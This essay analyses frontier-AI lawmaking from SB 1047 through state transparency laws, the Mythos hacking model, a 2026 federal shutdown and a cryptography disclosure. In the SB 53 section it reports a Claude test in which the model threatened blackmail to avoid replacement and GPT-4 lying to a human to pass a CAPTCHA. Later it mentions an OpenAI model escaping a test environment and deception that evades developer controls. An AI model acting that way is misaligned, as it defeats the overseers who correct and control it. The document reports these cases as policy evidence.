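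Wiener's statements support parts of both accounts. Zeff (2024) reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that Wiener called the amendments he had accepted "very reasonable" and believed they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. This confirms that Anthropic influenced the text and makes it hard to describe the changes as sabotage. But Wiener was trying to get the bill through its last votes, so he had reason to praise almost any compromise he had accepted. His statement doesn't show whether he thought the bill would have died without the changes.

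The same caution applies to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which presented the changes as the product of constructive talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin, who wrote it, worked for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that in November 2026 accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The two positions are compatible, since a campaigner can defend a compromise in public while resenting the company that demanded it.

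Some of this will stay unknown because the Assembly never voted on the July text, and Newsom never had to respond to a bill that Anthropic fully backed. The letters also leave out whatever the company told Wiener's staff in private, where it might have been more or less flexible than it was in writing.

### The five questions

Anthropic supplied a draft standard modelled on its own scaling policy and later gave SB 1047 lukewarm political backing, but it offered very little risk evidence. Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years and cited work with biodefence and cyber experts, but gave no results from that work. Newsom then vetoed the bill, partly because it lacked an empirical basis, which Anthropic was one of the few organisations able to provide.

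Anyone could check the letter's effect by comparing the texts, which is rare in lobbying. Anthropic's claim that its policy had proved effective and affordable was harder for legislators to check, because they had only the company's own account of how the policy had worked in practice.

The bill would have applied to any developer of a sufficiently large and expensive model, wherever it was based, if it did business in California. Companies that already had safety frameworks would have had the lowest compliance costs. If another company spent $50 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $1 billion, the final bill could have made that company responsible for the result as a new model. Anthropic's version would have set the threshold at $100 million and exempted the company doing the fine-tuning. Most of the requests in Anthropic's letter would have lowered costs for its rivals as well as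 for itself, so the letter is weak evidence that it was trying to raise rivals' costs. The letter fits better with Anthropic wanting the law to resemble its existing practices.

The veto left California law unchanged in 2024, but SB 1047 had a lasting influence on what legislators tried next. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it cited the lessons of SB 1047.

Some of the amendments would probably have happened without Anthropic, because legislators had already revised the bill often and were trying to satisfy many other critics. The most likely exception is the clause that makes the quality of a company's framework relevant to reasonable care, which closely follows the wording of Anthropic's request. The governor would most likely have vetoed the bill whatever Anthropic had written in July. It is less clear whether an outright endorsement in September, which Anthropic chose not to give,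 could have prevented the veto.

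## State transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two other experts how California should regulate frontier AI. The group reported in June 2025 and emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on some of its advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

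All three are transparency laws, so each company still decides how much risk its own safety framework allows. None of the laws lets a state block the release of a model because of what it can do.

### What the laws require

New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and, counting its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The frameworks must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight,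 or by escaping control.

A large developer's framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers and the protection of unreleased models from theft. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. New York and Illinois also copied California's requirement for confidential quarterly summaries on internal models.

The laws differ mainly in how quickly companies must report and who checks their claims. The comparison below uses the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

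| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
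| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle serious risks | None in this law | For employees who handle serious risks |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Old promises and new duties

Large developers were already doing much of what California's SB 53 requires. Legislators wrote in the bill that the major companies had made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not every company reported consistently. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill in a press release as codifying voluntary commitments by companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic agreed that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed.

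The most important new duty is that a company must follow its own framework. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can sue it for a penalty. The attorney general can also sue a large developer for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. The incident deadlines and the regular summaries on internal models were also new.

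Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it warned that without such a law developers would have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. Five months later, with the law in force, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its scaling policy.

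### What companies and trade groups wanted from SB 53

Anthropic and OpenAI helped make the case for SB 53 by publishing the results of their own tests. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, cites an experiment that Anthropic reported when it released Claude 4. The model learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and it indicated that it would blackmail him. The analysis also recounts how GPT-4, during testing, claimed to be visually impaired so that a human would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. These were examples of the empirical evidence that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047, although both came from artificial tests.

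The analysis also lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and risk assessments of internal models became confidential. Legislators took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. California's technology department can now only recommend changes.

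The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while three other business groups, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators amended it. These five groups are the most likely sources of the cuts, though the analysis does not match each change to the group that asked for it. Anthropic was the only developer the committee named among the supporters.

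Anthropic endorsed the bill after legislators had made these cuts. It then suggested ways to strengthen the law, such as requiring more detail about tests and letting regulators update the rules, a power close to the one legislators had just taken from the attorney general. In 2024, Anthropic had made its support for SB 1047 conditional on its requests, most of which would have made that bill less strict. This time it endorsed the bill before listing its requests, so legislators had little reason to grant them. Anthropic may have pushed harder for these changes in private, but in public it bargained harder to loosen SB 1047 than to strengthen this bill.

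*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from OpenAI's head of global affairs to Newsom, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with CAISI, so the proposal would have let it meet California's requirements without doing anything new. The code is backed by a binding European law, but the agreements with CAISI are voluntary.

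Legislators adopted a much narrower provision than Lehane requested. California's emergency services office may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if it is about as strict or stricter. A voluntary testing agreement would not replace the duty to publish a framework. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers, which would be surprising if his company were trying to burden start-ups.

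According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, and OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". Meta therefore did not publicly back the bill either. It belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wanted amendments.

### How New York's law came to resemble California's

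The New York legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. It would have prohibited companies from releasing unsafe models. Its threshold for covering developers was $100 million in spending on computing, rather than an amount of revenue.

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the New York legislature's entire bill with text taken almost verbatim from California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the legislature's bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments in March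 2026.

The sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Hochul had proposed replacing with California's 15 days. They also changed the wording so that a framework must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each risk, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" the risk. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the law and can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York's regulators have some of the flexibility that California's legislators refused to give theirs.

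The final version of New York's RAISE Act omits the ban on unsafe releases that its sponsors wanted and replaces their spending threshold with a revenue threshold. The revenue threshold leaves out companies that have raised a lot of money but sold little, as well as many Chinese developers. The final law also lacks the audits and whistleblower protection that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

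Hochul asked for the switch to California's text, but it is less clear who persuaded her. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, and Gounardes complained of "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". Neither names a company. Bores said that some in the industry had tried to present SB 53 as the ceiling on AI safety. If so, companies used a California law that their trade groups had helped to narrow as an argument against a stricter one in New York. Legislators who accept a weak first law because they expect to improve on it later may face the same argument.

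### Audits in Illinois

Illinois, by contrast, will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it has complied with the law, including its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but can insist that they be read on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted report.

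An auditor could discover that a company never ran a test it had promised, which readers of the published framework would be unlikely to discover. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the test was any good. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so Yew and Judge's comparison with credit-rating agencies still applies, despite the rules on payment. The state has a right only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

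TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported. That would be a serious problem if auditors had to decide whether a model was safe, but it matters less when they are checking whether a company did what it said it would do.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a fierce lobbying campaign by the technology industry in which neither company took part. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets. The amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's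 emergency management agency, so Anthropic's influence is hard to isolate. Clearer qualifications probably improved the bill, but the protection for company secrets could make audits less revealing. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

### Sacks's charge and the start-ups

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

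Clark called the attack perplexing and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He said the company would have preferred a federal standard but had backed SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

The texts of the laws support Clark on this point. A start-up that builds a product on Claude or GPT has not trained a frontier model, so none of the three laws covers it. They apparently do not cover a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model either, unless the start-up itself uses more than 10^26 operations, which very few can afford.

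A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. In California and Illinois it also may not retaliate against whistleblowers. But it doesn't need a safety framework, and Illinois doesn't require it to hire an auditor. The main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so the attorney general could not use them to fine the start-up even if it failed to report an incident. If its revenue grew just past $500 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be 0.2% of that revenue.

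That would do little to hurt small competitors. The change in SB 53's revenue threshold during 2025 also spared more companies. Sacks's claim about who was responsible is weak too, because Wiener had been working on AI safety legislation since before Anthropic's first letter about SB 1047, and SB 53's official sponsors were three advocacy groups. MultiState notes that New York also passed laws on chatbots and synthetic media in 2025. Such laws might well burden start-ups, but they are separate from the frontier laws that Anthropic backed.

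A more careful version of the charge would be about future laws. California's legislators wrote that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation, and from 2027 the technology department will recommend whether to change the thresholds. A start-up might reasonably fear that a later law will narrow this year's exemption. If Anthropic then campaigned to bring small companies under rules that Anthropic itself could easily afford to follow, Sacks would have much better evidence.

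### Are the laws too weak?

Critics on the other side object that the laws require too little. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standard for what companies disclose. A developer could comply by publishing a framework that tolerates a great deal of risk and then following it.

Clark compared the disclosures to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft. But this comparison supports the critics' point, because medicines and aircraft also have to pass safety tests before anyone can sell them. Anthropic itself had asked the Senate for similar tests for AI in 2023.

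These laws do little to restrain a reckless company, but they are more useful as a source of information. Legislators who later want to set a minimum standard can compare the companies' frameworks to see which safeguards are already in use. If there was capture here, it was what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the public still benefits from the laws. It also worked in the opposite direction from the capture Sacks described, since the changes legislators made for industry mostly loosened the rules.

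### Attempts to override the states

While state legislatures were considering these bills, Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban as part of President Trump's budget bill. OpenAI and Google pushed for the ban because they thought a jumble of state laws would create legal uncertainty, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that the country could not wait for Congress. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, and attempts to revive it later that year also failed.

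Anthropic's position was consistent with its support for SB 53, and it hurt the company politically by putting it at odds with the White House. OpenAI's position was consistent with its letter to Newsom. Both companies said they preferred national rules, but only OpenAI was willing to set the state laws aside before national rules existed.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. Hochul signed RAISE shortly afterwards (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 despite strong opposition from the administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). By then members of Congress were drafting bills to combine federal AI rules with limits on state ones, and Anthropic had its own federal proposal.

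SB 53 gave companies a smaller version of what they wanted by preventing California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The Assembly committee lists this restriction among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The Illinois law has a similar clause.

### The first year in California

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and described how the company would respond to an incident. Its publication shows that an experienced developer could meet the paperwork requirements on time, but is much weaker evidence that the law changed how the company behaved.

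Outsiders will find it hard to judge compliance from official sources. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, its emergency services office and attorney general will publish annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports that do not name the companies. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

The escape from a test environment that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 exposed a likely gap in SB 53. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, a company has to report an escape only if the model deceived its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt, and lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's test was of that kind. In 2025 legislators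 had limited some types of reportable incident to those that caused harm, as one of their concessions to the bill's opponents. That now looks like a mistake, because a state would want early warning of an escape even if it harmed nobody.

On 22 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Alex Goryachev (2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to meet stricter cybersecurity rules, and it cited its own model escape as evidence that voluntary measures had not been enough. A year earlier it had wanted the state to accept voluntary federal agreements in place of state requirements. Although OpenAI had obvious reasons to look responsible after an embarrassing incident, and its rivals would have to take the same precautions, it was asking for a rule that would have applied to its own recent failure.

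### The five questions

The developers gave legislators all three kinds of help: a draft standard in their frameworks, risk evidence from their published tests, and political backing from Anthropic, later joined by OpenAI in Illinois.

Legislators could read the test results but could not repeat the experiments. Once the laws are in force, the public can compare a company's framework with its reports on each model, and from 2028 auditors in Illinois will be able to examine the evidence behind those documents. Each company will still largely judge for itself whether its framework is strict enough.

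The laws mainly bind a handful of rich companies that already had frameworks. Complying costs these companies little, and Anthropic even less, since it had already published more than most. The cost will be a greater burden for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue and has no safety team. Many Chinese developers fall below the revenue threshold, so the laws do little about some of the competitors that worry American companies most.

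In 2024, no state law imposed general safety duties on frontier developers, but by the middle of 2026 three statutes did. The trade groups' influence is visible in what California left out, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's is more visible in what the laws contain, since the frameworks resemble documents the companies were already writing.

California would probably have passed a law like SB 53 without Anthropic's endorsement. An earlier version had cleared the Senate by 37 votes to 0, and Newsom had commissioned the report on which Wiener based the bill. In Illinois, according to the Daily Herald, only five senators voted against SB 315 and the House was unanimous, so the bill hardly needed two companies' support to pass. Their support may have widened the margin, though, because a legislator who heard from TechNet that audits were unworkable could reply that two of the companies that would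 be audited disagreed.

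## Cybersecurity demonstrations and the federal response in 2026

At the end of 2025 President Trump was trying to stop states from regulating AI, and nothing had replaced the federal reporting duty he had revoked in January. By June 2026 he had signed an order on testing AI models for hacking ability. Ten days later his government imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. Both steps followed Anthropic's 7 April announcement of a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

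### What Anthropic reported about Mythos

An attack on software usually needs a vulnerability, a flaw that an outsider can abuse, and an exploit, the code that abuses it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff tested the model on both. They put a program and its source code in an environment isolated from the internet and asked Mythos, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check them. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then assessed whether each reported flaw was real and important.

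Mythos found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Finding it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Mythos was also far better than earlier models at writing exploits. On a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in a newer version, Anthropic's previous best model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

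Mythos's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, without Anthropic training it specifically for hacking. Other developers were therefore likely to reach the same point just by making their models better at programming.

The public had to take much of this on trust, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Any change to the document changes the code, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from it. When Anthropic releases one of the documents, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had exactly that text in April. This stops Anthropic from inventing evidence later, but it doesn't show that the finding is correct.

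Anthropic also hired security professionals, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. The company calculated that if the remaining reports were equally reliable, they would include more than a thousand further critical flaws. That estimate is less certain, because Anthropic sent its reviewers the reports that looked most serious, and the others may be less reliable.

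Anthropic didn't release Mythos to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to repair their own systems before such abilities spread. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. By early June the group had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

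### What outsiders could confirm

The UK AI Security Institute soon published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested whether models could take over a simulated company network. This required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all of them, in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. Anthropic's previous best model averaged 16.

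The simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had taken over the same network in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in three of ten attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos.

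The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well models write exploits, so the results support Anthropic's claim of a big advance in exploit writing.

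The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was more than three and a half times the 2025 level. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing to look for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used several AI tools before they tried Mythos. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

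Even so, governments could check this evidence much more easily than the warnings about biological weapons. Anyone who has an exploit's code can quickly test whether it takes over a computer. The Active Site trial needed 153 people and eight weeks, and experts still disagree about what it showed.

### The officials who heard about it

Anthropic had poor relations with the administration when it announced Mythos. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), some officials had relished applying that label.

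Senior federal officials took Anthropic's Mythos model seriously. About a week before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call about AI-enabled cyberattacks with the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to a CNBC story relayed in *Vance, Bessent held AI security talks before Mythos release* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them about the model (meeting date from Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026). Ten days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House, which called the talks productive and wanted wider access to the model.

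Only some federal agencies had access to Mythos. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, had no access, although Anthropic had briefed it and the Commerce Department. CAISI was reportedly testing the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic, was using it. An agency that is briefed on a model but can't run it has to accept the developer's description, as the senators did in 2023.

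### The executive order of June 2026

On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before their release. Officials had described early plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, went further and suggested releasing risky models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

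The president was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, who had left his White House job, raised concerns. The president signed a revised version on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found the two texts substantially the same. The main change reduced the time the government could have a dangerous model before its release to other partners from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

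The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to act but makes participation voluntary for companies. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry could share newly found flaws and distribute patches. They had 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government early access and help it choose "trusted partners", the organisations that will receive the model before everyone else. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licences or approval before release.

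Biden's order had made companies report their test results, and its compute threshold was public, so a developer could work out in advance whether the duty applied. Trump's order requires nothing of developers, but it defines a dangerous model by its capabilities. Capability is a better measure of danger than size, and Newsom had criticized SB 1047 partly for relying on size. But outsiders can't see the classified tests, so they can't judge whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold or applies it equally to every company.

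The order was still a large change for this administration. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). CAISI had been doing such tests by agreement for some time, but the White House had not backed them with its own authority.

### Nineteen days offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S.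 battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that officials had given the company 90 minutes to comply.

The letter did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had taken its concerns to Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so it had little to gain from a shutdown.

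Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. If so, the shutdown took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the directive contained no technical argument to weigh against the company's tests.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then it had trained a new filter against the reported weakness, though the filter also blocked harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily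 strong.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any power to require approval. The disclaimer did not protect Anthropic because the directive relied on export controls.

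The day before the directive arrived, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted that power to rest on outside testing and to include safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic was putting the same terms into a legislative proposal. The June directive included the power but not the safeguards. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that the government's approach felt "very ad hoc". Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, suggested regular assessments of the strongest models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, because companies in a hurry to launch will press for any pre-release test to be quick.

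### Does the shutdown disprove capture?

Anthropic lost its newest products for 19 days while it was preparing to sell shares, which is strong evidence that it was not dictating federal policy. Yao Xu and Guo Borui reach a similar conclusion in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They think Anthropic's proposals suit its commercial interests, since it already pays for the kind of testing it wants to require, but they note that moving closer to the government did not get it an exemption.

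However, a company that helps shape one decision can still have the next go against it. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach behind the June order. Before Fable 5 came out, Alberto argued in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that the order looked like a generalisation of what Anthropic already did. He expected it to create two classes of developer, those friendly with the government and those that businesses and investors would distrust.

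In the order, "trusted partners" are the organisations that get a model early. Alberto misreads this one detail, treating the term as a status that developers earn by participating. His worry still applies in a different form, because a bank or software company that can look for its own flaws with the best model has an advantage over competitors that can't, and the developer helps decide who gets early access. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order has no criteria for choosing partners.

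Starting with large companies made sense for the public because billions of people use software from Apple, Google and Microsoft, so one patch there protects far more people than a patch at a small firm. Restricted access becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, especially if similar models are on general sale. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 in the normal way, and no catastrophe followed. In September it, too, initially limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October Anthropic opened its programme, with three levels of access, to all qualified security professionals. That helps smaller defenders, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

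Under Carpenter and Moss's test of capture, a critic would need to show that this arrangement protected the public less well than a realistic alternative would have, and that Anthropic sought that result. Nobody has shown either. The arrangement does give a few large firms an advantage, but so far that looks more like a side effect of a defensible emergency measure than capture.

Free-market critics blame Anthropic for inviting government restrictions by describing its products as dangerous. Jon Decker makes this argument in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), and writes that the government went on to put export controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If officials respond to frank warnings with sudden bans, developers have a reason to warn them less. That would undermine the first premise of the case for a cautious developer,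 that it reports the dangers it sees.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch can remove them. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics, and both companies will move their systems to them by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

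*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies did not name the algorithms affected by their December findings and will not publish their methods. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and another on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

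Secrecy makes a finding like this hard to judge. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's comments on the July work, explains that outsiders can easily check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. An attack that only makes a cipher somewhat faster to break is much harder to verify, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. A company with a complete attack could convince outsiders without revealing its method by breaking a key they had chosen, but they would need to know which algorithm is weak to set the challenge.

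On 2 December, the NSA urged a faster move to the new standards. The companies confirmed that their discoveries were behind the announcement, so a government agency was publicly backing a finding whose details remained secret. The public therefore has to rely on people who have seen those details.

Such backing gives much more reason to believe a finding if the agency has checked it. Suppose companies have 1,000 real findings and 1,000 mistaken or exaggerated ones, and announce 900 of the real ones and 300 of the others. Then 75% of the announced findings are real. If an agency examines all 1,200 and confirms 95% of the real findings and 5% of the others, it confirms 855 real findings and 15 bad ones, so about 98% of the findings it backs are real. If the agency only repeats what the companies tell it, it confirms all 1,200, and the share that are real stays at 75%.

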